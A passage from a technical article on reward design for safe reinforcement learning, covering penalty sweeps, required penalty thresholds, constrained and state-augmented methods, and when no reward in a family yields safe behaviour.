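In the monitoring problem, suppose the agent must spend at least 60% of its time in region 1 and may ignore region 2. The designer repeats the earlier sweep, with w2 at 0 and nine values of w1 from 0.1 to 0.9. Under all nine rewards, the agent still does best by alternating between regions 0 and 1. It then spends only half its time in region 1, so all nine fail. Raising w1 above 1 would make the reward safe, because the agent would then do best by staying in region 1.

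For any fixed policy, the return x0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 is linear in the weights. There are only finitely many policies that fix one action per state, and at least one of them is always optimal. As the weights change, the same policy stays optimal until another overtakes it. The possible weights therefore divide into zones, each with its own best behaviour:

| Weights | Best behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|
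| Both below 1, w1 larger | alternate between 0 and 1 | (1 + w1)/2 |
| Both below 1, w2 larger | alternate between 0 and 2 | (1 + w2)/2 |
| w1 above 1 and larger than w2 | stay in 1 | w1 |
| w2 above 1 and larger than w1 | stay in 2 | w2 |

All nine weights in the sweep lie in the same zone, below 1, so the nine runs gave the designer no more information than one run would have. Testing thousands more weights below 1 would not have added any.

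The same geometry lets the designer rule out rewards without trying them. If a policy is optimal at two settings of the weights, it is optimal everywhere on the straight line between them, because its lead over any rival changes linearly along that line and so can't become negative between two ends where it isn't negative. If the policy is unsafe, no reward on that line is a safe member. In the example, the failures at 0.1 and 0.9 rule out every value in between, whereas random draws alone couldn't, however many the designer made.

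With a single penalty weight, one failure can rule out even more. Let R be the main reward that a policy collects and N the amount of penalised behaviour. Suppose policy A is optimal at penalty a, and policy B is optimal at a larger penalty b. Then

R(A) − a·N(A) ≥ R(B) − a·N(B)

R(B) − b·N(B) ≥ R(A) − b·N(A)

Adding these gives (b − a)(N(A) − N(B)) ≥ 0, so B does no more of the penalised behaviour than A. If safety means keeping N below a limit, a failure at 100 therefore rules out every smaller penalty. In a sweep of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, only the last run matters. (If the requirement also includes useful work, a smaller penalty may still succeed where 100 fails.)

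### How large a penalty has to be

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calculates the penalty needed to keep a satellite safe in a simple model. The satellite must stay between 1 and 15 units from the body it orbits, and can fire a thruster inwards or outwards. It earns 1 point for each step it spends between 9 and 11 units out, and receives a penalty if it crashes or drifts out of range. The penalty had to reach 111, more than 100 times the per-step reward, before the optimal policy was safe from every start where safety was possible. A designer who tested all those starts with penalties of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would find that each penalty produced unsafe behaviour from at least one start.

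The threshold is high because the reward does not depend on speed. A satellite moving too fast to stop still collects points as it crosses the rewarded band, and the penalty comes later. Each step of delay multiplied the weight of a future reward by 0.6, so a penalty ten steps away counted for only 0.6% of its size.

Other rewards gave very different thresholds for the same satellite. When it earned a point only for resting at exactly 10 units, any crash penalty above zero was enough. When it instead lost points for moving fast and using the thruster, the crash penalty had to reach 136, because crashing stopped those losses.

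Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty that is always large enough if the environment has no randomness. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the discount factor is γ, and an agent that can no longer avoid failure will fail within H steps. After failing, it pays a penalty C at every step forever. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties start. At worst, a safe action earns r_min forever. The safe action is better even in this comparison if

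C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives:

| Discount factor per step | Steps until failure | Sufficient penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 164 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 |

A designer who applies the penalty only once must divide these figures by 1 − γ, which raises 0.11 to about 11 and 193 to about 1,930.

The formula assumes the worst case, so a smaller penalty may be enough. But the required penalty can still grow steeply, as Massiani and colleagues show with an example that has an exact threshold. A robot loses 1 point per unit of time while driving to the safe end of a shelf and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off it. With the settings they plot, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 295 if it lasts five.

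Randomness can raise the threshold further. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that end in either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the unsafe ending as unlikely as possible, and prove that a penalty is large enough if it exceeds both the largest ordinary negative reward and

(r_max − r_min) × T / Δ

Here T is the longest average time any policy takes to finish, and Δ is the smallest difference between two policies in the probability of a safe ending. Suppose rewards span 1 point, T is 20 steps, and a careful route reduces the risk by only one percentage point. The penalty then changes the comparison between the two routes by only a hundredth of its size, so the formula gives a required penalty of 2,000. If the choice of route completely decided whether the ending was safe, a penalty of 20 would be enough.

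Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this claim is too strong. If an agent can step straight to either a goal worth 1 or an unsafe state worth 0, it will choose the goal even with no penalty. A designer should treat the formula as an upper limit on the penalty needed.

A finite penalty doesn't always give the right behaviour, but Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough one does if the environment has no randomness, rewards are bounded and discounted, the agent starts where safety is possible, and there is a limit to how long it can delay an inevitable failure. Once the penalty exceeds some threshold, every optimal policy is safe and collects as much reward as any safe policy can, so raising the penalty further doesn't change which policies are optimal.

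This result applies when the agent must never fail. If the designer accepts some risk, there may be no penalty that makes the agent take the right amount of it. In a two-state example from the same paper, the agent is allowed to take a risky but rewarding action with probability up to 10%. At any penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the action, and at any penalty above 10, it never does. The larger penalties are safe, but the agent loses the reward that the permitted risk would have earned.

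### When a large penalty disrupts training

A large penalty can stop the optimiser from working, as it did in the Doom environments, so a designer cannot rely on an enormous penalty to keep an agent from ever failing, even though this would work in theory. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a small grid with lava, where agents took longer to learn when the penalty was larger.

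Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, trained a small language model to act as a therapist for simulated patients. The reward added up nine skill scores, each between 0 and 1, and subtracted a penalty for each of four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as failing to address an imminent risk. They tried four penalties:

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% violation rate |
| 0.1 | 13% violation rate |
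| 0.2 | training often became unstable |
| 1.0 | training often became unstable |

The untrained model had a violation rate of 38%, so training without a penalty made it slightly less safe. These rates come from a language-model judge. Human judges put the rate for the model trained with a penalty of 0.1 at 20%.

Huang and colleagues explain that the larger penalties often made the total reward negative early in training and restricted exploration too much. Restricted exploration is the more convincing explanation, because they used GRPO, which compares attempts with one another, so a negative total shouldn't matter in itself.

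A designer who required a violation rate below 10% would have recorded four failures in this sweep. Two of these, the runs at 0.2 and 1.0, are not evidence against their rewards, because training broke down before it reached the behaviour that scores highest under them. By the argument above, the optimal policy at 0.2 commits no more violations than the optimal policy at 0.1. The designer should count the two unstable runs as optimiser failures and leave them out of n.

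### Constraints or fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that if a requirement is non-negotiable, the designer should state it as a constraint, such as "at least 70%", instead of searching for a fixed penalty. They recommend a training method that enforces the constraint, such as the weight-adjusting method Roy and colleagues used.

Their main practical complaint is that a designer can't tell from a weight how closely the trained model will meet the requirement. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or less. The six largest raised it to 75% or more, which met the requirement but reduced accuracy. The weight that came closest to 70% gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for the method that adjusts the weight.

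That method has its own setting, which controls how fast the weight changes, but the method reached the target with 15 of the 20 values tried. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep might have found a good fixed weight between 1 and 2.15, where the average jumped.

They also object that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning. Unlike a stated limit, a penalty weight gives no threshold that anyone can check a model against.

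Ramirez and colleagues accept that fixed penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, need no extra machinery and often work well enough. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that methods that adjust the weight do so late, so the agent behaves unsafely while the weight is small and too cautiously once it has grown. Training can swing back and forth between the two. They also say that fixed penalties need careful tuning and often have to be large.

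A well-chosen fixed penalty can work very well. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a simulated 60-kilogram, four-legged robot to walk without tilting more than about 10 degrees. With a fixed penalty, the robot exceeded the limit in only three of 25,000 steps, though the researchers had to find good settings by grid search. Their method avoids most of this tuning by shifting weight from speed to safety as the robot nears the limit. If the robot leans in only one direction, the penalty gets a quarter of the total weight at half the permitted tilt and all of it at the limit.

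Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, argue for a different kind of penalty, which is zero while the agent meets the requirement and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. They study agents that must explore as widely as possible while meeting a requirement. They prove that the final policy comes close to both achieving the best possible result and meeting the requirement, whereas earlier guarantees covered only an average over the policies produced during training. They add that methods without an adjusting weight can have fewer settings to tune.

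The monitoring problem shows the difference. Suppose the agent must again spend 60% of its time in region 1, but w1 and w2 are both 0, and the designer subtracts β(0.6 − x1)² whenever x1 is below 0.6. The best policy avoids region 2, so its return before the penalty is 1 − x1. For β of 5 or more, the best share of time in region 1 is then

x1 = 0.6 − 1/(2β)

This is 59% when β is 50 and 59.9% when β is 500. A designer who sets β to 50 can get exactly 60% by aiming for 61%. If the designer instead adjusts w1 and uses no squared penalty, the best share jumps from 50% to 100% as w1 passes 1.

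Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude penalties on the size of a violation from their criticism, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. If the agent must never enter a failure state, a large enough fixed penalty is correct under the conditions Massiani and colleagues give. If the agent must reach a certain level, a fixed weight often overshoots or falls short of it, and the designer should build that level into training.

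### Searching the rest of the family

If every reward tried so far has failed, the designer should test the two extremes, no penalty and the penalty alone, before trying more values in between. Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so training on the penalty alone shows which policies ever larger penalties would favour, without using large numbers. In the satellite example, any positive penalty is enough once the main reward is zero. If the best policy under the penalty alone is still unsafe, even though safe policies exist, the penalty is probably measuring the wrong thing.

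If the two extremes produce different policies, the designer can calculate the weight at which one overtakes the other. In the monitoring problem with w2 = 0, the best policy at w1 = 0.5 has a return of 0.5 + 0.5·w1, and the best policy at w1 = 2 has a return of w1. Both returns equal 1 at w1 = 1. The designer then finds the best return any policy can achieve at that weight. It is also 1, so no third policy beats both anywhere between 0.5 and 2, and three tests are enough to cover the whole range. If a third policy had done better at the crossing point, the designer would have repeated the calculation on either side of it. The threshold of 7.774 in the pit example comes from the same kind of comparison.

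In a large environment, the designer may only be able to train agents and watch them. If the reward has a single penalty, the designer can still search for its weight by repeatedly halving an interval of weights, even when every run so far has failed, provided the two ends fail in opposite ways. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, searched for a network with half its parameters at zero. One starting weight left 25% of the parameters in use and the other left 85%, so the search could close in on a good weight between them. With several weights there is no single interval to halve, but in a small environment a linear programme can search all the weights at once.

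## When no reward in the family favours safe behaviour

In a finite environment where the agent can see the whole state, any policy that fixes one action per state is optimal under some reward. One such reward gives 1 point whenever the agent takes the policy's action in a state the policy visits, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy earns the maximum of 1 at every step. An agent that departs from it earns 0 at that step and, if future rewards are discounted, can never make up the loss. The policy is therefore the only optimal one, except that its actions in states it never reaches could differ.

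In the monitoring problem, if the agent must spend a quarter of its time in region 1, the designer can give a point for each move from region 0 to region 1 and for each move back. The agent then does best by alternating between the two. (The return here is a long-run average, so a few wrong moves at the start cost nothing, but they don't change the long-run shares of time either.)

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the problem of favouring a single policy in this way "rather trivial". Banihashem and colleagues prove that a reward with a safety margin also exists whenever at least one such policy is admissible. Finding one close to the original reward is much harder, because there may be exponentially many admissible policies to aim for. They prove that, assuming P ≠ NP as most computer scientists do, no fast algorithm can guarantee a change to the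 reward within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest possible, where n is the number of state-action pairs. Once the designer has picked a policy, a fast algorithm can find a reward that requires close to the smallest change for that policy.

A reward that lists the right actions has little practical use, because the designer must already know the safe policy. But such a reward exists whenever some safe policy fixes one action per state, so a family that includes every possible reward then always has a safe member. The reward cause can therefore arise in only three ways: the family leaves out the rewards that would work, every safe policy has to randomise or remember the past, or one reward has to work in several environments.

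### Safe policies that must randomise

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues set both minimums in the monitoring problem to 1/3. The agent can behave safely by tossing a coin in every region to choose between its two options, since it then spends a third of its time in each region in the long run. But any policy that fixes one action per region is unsafe, because it always leaves region 0 for the same neighbour and never visits the other.

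No reward that depends only on the current state and action can be a safe member here, even if it rewards particular moves. Every such reward has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and here that policy is unsafe. At best, the designer can find a tied member, for which a safe policy is also optimal.

For the family with weights w1 and w2, these are all the cases, leaving out those that only swap regions 1 and 2:

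| Weights | Optimal behaviour | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, w1 larger | alternate between 0 and 1 | no, region 2 gets no time |
| Both below 1 and equal | leave 0 for either neighbour and come straight back | no, regions 1 and 2 share only half the time |
| w1 = 1, w2 smaller | anything that avoids region 2 | no, region 2 gets no time |
| w1 above 1 and larger than w2 | stay in 1 | no, region 2 gets no time |
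| Equal and above 1 | pick region 1 or 2 and stay there | no, one region gets no time |
| Both equal to 1 | anything | sometimes |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' list leaves out equal weights above 1, which are easy to misjudge. If both weights are 2, the agent could toss a coin at the start to choose a region and then stay there. Like the coin-tossing guard, it would meet both minimums in expectation but never both in a single run.

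On a graph of x1 against x2, the shares that the agent can achieve fill a four-sided shape whose corners are the four fixed behaviours: alternating between 0 and 1, alternating between 0 and 2, staying in 1, and staying in 2. A weighted sum of the shares is highest at one corner, along one edge, or everywhere if the sum is constant. The safe shares include no corner and touch only the edge between staying in 1 and staying in 2, which is the coin-tossing case. Only the constant reward, with both weights equal to 1, makes a safe policy optimal.

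Under this tied reward, an agent that keeps tossing a coin in every region happens to meet both minimums exactly. If the minimums were 0.4, the same agent would be unsafe, even though a safe policy would still exist and be optimal under this reward.

### Why the best weights don't give the best policy

A well-known theorem seems to promise more than this. Suppose the designer wants the agent to spend as much time as possible in region 0 while meeting both minimums. The most it can spend there is 1/3. Now replace the minimums with weights, and for each pair of weights find the highest value any policy can reach of

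x0 + w1·(x1 − 1/3) + w2·(x2 − 1/3)

When the weights are zero or positive, this highest value can't be below 1/3, because the coin-tossing agent always gets exactly 1/3. The theorem says that for the best choice of weights it equals 1/3. In the usual terminology, the duality gap is zero:

| w1 and w2 | Highest value |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.67 |

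The designer can therefore find the right weights, 1 and 1, and the right value, 1/3, by minimising over the weights. But the theorem doesn't supply the policy, because every policy is optimal at those weights, including the best safe one. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, finding the right policy among them is as hard as the original problem.

The same thing happens whenever the best safe policy has to randomise. At the best weights, that policy is optimal, but some policy that fixes one action per state is also optimal, so the two tie.

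This also affects the methods that adjust the weights during training, which the previous section recommended for requirements with a definite level. In the monitoring problem, the weights keep rising and falling around 1, and the agent keeps switching between fixed behaviours. The shares are right on average over the whole of training, but if the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the agent will probably neglect one of the regions. The average of all the policies from training would be safe, but using it would require storing thousands of neural networks, which is impractical.

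### Testing a restricted family

Where a safe policy fixes one action per state, the question is whether the family contains a reward that favours it. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for the unrestricted version of a similar question. The designer lists the acceptable policies, and the algorithm either finds a reward that makes all of them optimal and all others worse, or reports that none exists:

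1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how much discounted time it spends in each state. Its return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
3. Use a linear programme to look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and give the policies from step 2 a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible.
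4. If the largest ε is above zero, output the rewards. Otherwise no reward works.

Comparing only one-action changes greatly reduces the number of comparisons. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, but only 30 differ from a given policy in one action. These are enough because any non-optimal policy can be improved one action at a time until it is optimal. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, a chain of such improvements would lead to it from an acceptable policy. The first unacceptable policy on that chain would be one of those from step 2, but the programme has already made all of them worse.

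A designer with a restricted family can adapt this method. Suppose the reward is a main reward plus a weighted sum of given features, such as collisions or time in a certain region. The return of each policy is then its main reward plus the weighted sum of the features it collects, so the unknowns in the linear programme are the weights. Safety also asks for less than Abel and colleagues' task. The designer picks one safe policy and requires it to beat every unsafe policy by at least ε, but doesn't need the other safe policies to be optimal. If the largest ε is above zero, the weights give a safe member. If it is zero or less for every safe policy the designer could have picked, the family has none. (When the requirement is a set of minimums, it is enough to consider policies that fix one action per state.)

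For example, suppose c1 is 1/4, c2 is 0, and the designer uses a single weight w for time in either region 1 or region 2:

| Behaviour | Return | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between 0 and 1 | (1 + w)/2 | yes |
| Alternate between 0 and 2 | (1 + w)/2 | no |
| Stay in 1 | w | yes |
| Stay in 2 | w | no |

Each safe behaviour has the same return as some unsafe behaviour, so ε can't exceed zero and no value of w gives a safe member. This result covers all of the infinitely many rewards in the family, whereas a sweep, with its 3/n bound, can only show that safe members are rare. If the designer uses separate weights between 0 and 1, the programme finds w1 = 1 and w2 = 0. Both safe behaviours then earn 1, and the better unsafe one earns 0.5.

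When the programme fails, there is again a certificate, this time proving that no reward in the family favours safe behaviour. If the weights can take any value, the certificate is a mixture of unsafe policies that collects exactly as much of every feature as the safe policy and at least as much of the main reward. In Krakovna and colleagues' Box environment, the unsafe path alone is a certificate, because it incurs the same maximum penalty as the safe path and reaches the goal sooner. The certificate also shows the designer that the family lacks a feature that differs between the safe policy and the mixture.

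In a larger environment the designer can't list every unsafe policy, but can require the chosen policy to earn more than any policy that differs from it in one action. This is stricter than necessary, because it also forbids ties with other safe policies. States that the chosen policy never visits need care. For example, an agent that alternates between regions 0 and 1 earns the same whether its policy for region 2 is to stay or to leave. But that choice matters if the changed action takes the agent to region 2, so the designer has to compare the chosen policy with the best behaviour available after the change.

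Restricting the family further, by limiting the values rewards can take, can make the search hard. Abel and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time when rewards can take any value. But they prove that if each state's reward must be 0 or 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether any reward ranks a given list of policies correctly.

### Inexpressible tasks that still have safe members

Published results about what rewards can't express often concern a stricter requirement than safety. In Abel and colleagues' earlier example, the agent should use each action in exactly one of two states. This task is inexpressible in their sense, but a reward in the family still produces safe behaviour. The designer can give a point for taking the first action in the left state and a point for taking the second action in the right state.

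The same caution applies to their experiments, which don't estimate how often the reward cause occurs. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But every acceptable policy fixed one action per state, so a reward for taking any one policy's actions would have been a safe member of the family, except where an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differed only in states the agent never reaches.

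Skalse and Abate use an even stricter standard, by which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, from best to worst. By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. It can't express "maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold", except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold.

They chose this standard because optimisers rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the other policies matters too. That is a good reason to want a safety margin. But even if no single reward can express a safety constraint by this standard, some rewards may still have safe optimal policies.

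Abel and colleagues also tested whether a reward designed by their algorithm works in training, using a small grid with a goal, a fire, and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not lead into it and relied on slipping to make progress. With the designed reward, Q-learning soon learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close to them without matching either, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour.

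### One reward for several environments

No single reward may work in both of two environments, even when each has a suitable reward of its own. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that share three states and two actions. From the start state, the agent moves at random to state 1 or state 2. In one environment, the first action then keeps it there and the second moves it to the other of these two states. In the other environment, the effects are reversed. In both environments, the agent should take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2.

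In the first environment, that policy takes the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so the designer can reward state 1 and penalise state 2. In the second, the same policy keeps the agent in state 2, so the designer has to do the opposite. No reward that depends only on the state works in both.

The proof covers only rewards of that kind, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that also depend on the action. Their own pair isn't such an example, because a designer could reward the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2. In general, if the same policy is safe in every environment and always takes the same action in a given state, rewarding those actions works in all of the environments.

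The problem is harder to fix when the safe policy differs between environments and the state doesn't show which one the agent is in. Suppose a delivery robot must keep left in one country and right in another, on identical roads. If its state doesn't record the country, any given policy earns the same return in both countries, so a policy that is optimal in one is also optimal in the other. Adding the country to the state solves the problem, because the two environments become parts of one larger environment.

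If the designer has a finite list of environments, Abel and colleagues combine the conditions from all of them in the linear programme, which either finds a single reward that satisfies every condition or shows that none exists.

### Objectives that fail as a class

Designers often have to write a reward without knowing the environment in detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an extreme case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. The designer commits to a reward that depends on outcomes, not actions. A very capable agent then learns the environment and finds the optimal policy for that reward.

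They prove that for the agent's average performance to reach a safety threshold, the reward must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's true preferences. A capable agent trying to bring about a particular outcome has some chance of success, averaged over the possible environments, and p is that chance for the easiest outcome. D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of optimising an arbitrary reward. If the best outcome scores 1, the threshold is 0.5 and optimising an arbitrary reward scores about 0.001, then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward must then contain at least about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

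The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the designer has to describe a long list of alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It treats the true score of each outcome as an independent random draw, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. It also assumes that the scores are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a score, and argue that grouping doesn't help if all the outcomes in a group are possible in exactly the same environments. The extended result depends heavily on that condition. If the agent could almost always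 reach a recognisable group of safe outcomes, such as leaving things roughly as they are, the factor 1/p would fall to about 1.

The result is also an average over many possible preferences, so a short reward could still be safe by luck. But where the assumptions roughly hold, a designer who varies a few weights in an outcome-based reward should expect every sufficiently capable agent to fail. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capability, for example by keeping its policy close to a starting policy or by stopping training early. They prove that, under mild conditions and with the right limit, even a reward containing very little information can improve on behaviour chosen with no information. They would prefer to keep the agent's full capability, and suggest updating the reward as the agent acts and the designer responds.

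*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), by the same researchers, describes another class of rewards that fails, this time in a single environment with three states: a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant step worth −1, and a goal worth M. Each time the agent tries to leave the waiting state, it has a small probability ε of reaching the unpleasant step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, after which it returns to the waiting state.

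If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps waiting, one at the unpleasant step and one at the goal. It earns an average of 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. If the designer gives the unpleasant step a positive reward because it leads to the goal, and that reward exceeds 1.25, the agent earns more by staying there forever. Its true average then falls to −1, the lowest possible.

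This error can arise when a designer learns the reward from people's choices. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still choose them for their health, and a standard learning method will assign reward to the vegetables themselves. The learned reward then mixes a state's true reward with its value, which includes the rewards that the state leads to. In the example with M = 20, a mixture with about 13% value is enough to make the agent stay at the unpleasant step.

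Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value in the mixture, however small, every reward with at least that share produces the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also show that more data may not help, because if people compare single steps and judge each by where it leads, the method learns only the value, even from unlimited data.

The order of the conditions matters, because in any given version of the environment a slight enough mixture is still harmless. The theorem also covers only this one environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can reach a rewarding state only rarely but can stay in an unrewarding state that leads to it. They leave a general proof to future work.

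### Adding memory to the state

If every safe policy has to randomise, the designer can often replace the randomness with memory. With both minimums at 1/3, an agent could repeat the six-step route 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2 and spend exactly a third of its time in each region on every run. This isn't a policy in the sense used so far, because the agent sometimes leaves region 0 for region 1 and sometimes for region 2. But if the state also records the agent's place in the route, the agent takes one fixed action in each of the six resulting states. The designer can then reward those actions, so the larger environment has a safe member.

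Some requirements need a policy with memory even when it doesn't have to randomise. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) give the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. The right route depends on how much charge the car has used. They add the total cost so far to the state, and penalise the agent only once that total passes a limit. They prove that an infinite penalty makes the best policy keep every run within the limit, if any policy can do so. For a limit on the average cost, a large enough finite penalty is usually enough.

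Jiang and colleagues tested this on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent had to reach a goal while passing through no more than about one pit. Their two algorithms met the limit after about 1,000 training episodes. A competing method earned more reward but passed through more than twice as many pits as allowed. These results are averages over five runs. Jiang and colleagues note that the designer may have to tune the penalty for each environment. In one test, a penalty weight of 0.001 had almost no effect, while weights of 1, 5 and 10 worked well.

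Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply a similar idea to requirements on long-run averages, like those in the monitoring problem. The state includes a running shortfall z, which grows when the agent falls behind the requirement and shrinks when it gets ahead. If a step changes the shortfall from z to z′, the agent receives

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

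where r is the ordinary reward. The penalty Φ is zero when there is no shortfall, rises slowly at first and then climbs in a straight line. An agent that catches up gets back what it lost by falling behind, so over a whole run the penalties add up to Φ of the final shortfall. The reward function never changes during training, which avoids the instability of moving weights.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall and the reward lost while learning are each at most √T after T steps, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Training 100 times as long therefore makes the bound on the average shortfall per step about ten times smaller. The proof requires a small, finite environment and a policy that exceeds the requirement by a known margin. It also requires a best policy that depends only on the current state, and some environments don't have one.

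### Letting the weights change after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the weights themselves to the state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for every combination of weights, with no attempt to find the right combination. After training, the weights keep changing. At the end of each short period, the weight for each region changes by

−η × (share of the period spent there − required share)

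where η is a step size, and no weight may fall below zero. A region that gets too little time therefore gains weight until the agent returns to it.

In the monitoring problem, suppose both minimums are 1/3, η is 0.5, and both weights start at zero. The agent begins by alternating between region 0 and whichever neighbour, region 1 or region 2, has the larger weight. That neighbour gets half the period, so its weight falls by 1/12 while the other's rises by 1/6, and the agent then switches to the other. Regions 1 and 2 together need two thirds of the time but get only half, so the total weight keeps rising. After about two dozen periods, one of the weights passes 1 and the agent stays in that region for a whole period. From then on, it switches between staying and alternating as the weights cross 1.

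The sequence of behaviours is safe even though none of them is safe by itself. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run shares in any run meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the return comes close to the best possible, with a smaller gap for smaller η. They assume that some policy exceeds every minimum by a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent has learned the best behaviour for each set of weights.

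A method that adjusts the weights and the policy together had to relearn the corresponding behaviour when a weight passed 1. This took about 8,000 periods of ten steps, during which the region still got too little time. The agent that had already learned a behaviour for every set of weights switched at once.

They also tested the method in a continuous square arena, where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. This was a fairly easy test, since the minimums added up to only half the agent's time and no other reward competed with them.

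The designer has to keep the updates running while the agent is in use, because an agent with frozen weights goes back to a single fixed behaviour. The evaluator also has to watch long enough to see several switches, or may call a safe agent unsafe.

### Using several reward signals

A designer can also give each requirement its own reward signal and set a minimum return for each signal. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this method can separate any list of acceptable policies from any list of unacceptable ones, provided that each policy fixes one action per state and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one.

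Abel and colleagues' two-state example needs only two signals. One adds a point each time the agent uses the second action, and the other subtracts a point. With Miura's discount factor of 0.9, an agent scores 10 on the first signal if it always uses the second action and 0 if it never does. The two acceptable policies use that action in only one state and score about 5. Requiring at least 2 on the first signal and at least −8 on the second therefore accepts both of these policies and rejects the others.

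Miura's proof uses the geometry of occupancy measures. A policy that fixes one action per state is a corner of the set of achievable occupancy measures, so it is never a mixture of other policies. The designer can always cut off an unacceptable corner with a straight boundary, and each boundary corresponds to one signal and its minimum. A single signal is enough only if no mixture of acceptable policies matches a mixture of unacceptable ones.

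In the worst case the designer needs one signal for every unacceptable policy, which could mean millions, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding them. Policies that aren't on either list may also meet the minimums. For example, an agent that tosses a coin in both states scores 5 on the first signal and passes, although it doesn't use each action in exactly one state. The monitoring problem avoids these difficulties because its requirement is already a pair of minimums, so the designer needs only two signals, time in region 1 and time in region 2.

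## Which test to run first, and how to read the results together

A designer can run most of the tests with a single safe policy. Suppose a whole sweep has failed and the designer has one reference policy that is known to be safe. It helps in three ways:

- Its existence shows that the environment permits safe behaviour.
- The evaluator's verdict on it shows whether the evaluator accepts at least one safe policy.
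- Its return under each tested reward, compared with the return of the agent trained on that reward, helps to separate a weak optimiser from a bad reward.

None of this requires training another agent. In the video-game sweep with 343 agents, the designer would only need to run the reference policy long enough to measure four totals: the main reward, the steps spent looking away from the marker, the steps in lava and the steps without energy. Its return under all 343 rewards is then simple arithmetic. (If the optimiser discounts later rewards, the designer must discount the totals in the same way.)

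The designer can also score each of the 343 trained agents under the other 342 rewards. If some agent earns more under a reward than the agent trained on it, the optimiser didn't find the best behaviour for that reward. This check doesn't need a reference policy, but it doesn't show whether the best behaviour under that reward is safe.

### Knowing that the reference policy is safe

The suspect evaluator can't establish that the reference policy is safe. If the designer calls a policy safe because the evaluator passed it, running the evaluator again tests nothing. A high return under the suspect reward isn't evidence of safety either. A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes, and language-model judges often make the same ones.

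In the monitoring problem, the designer can count the steps in each region by hand. In a simulator, they can read the relevant quantity directly, for example by comparing the agent's position with the map of the lava. In a working system, the reference may be a simple rule-based controller with a long record of safe use.

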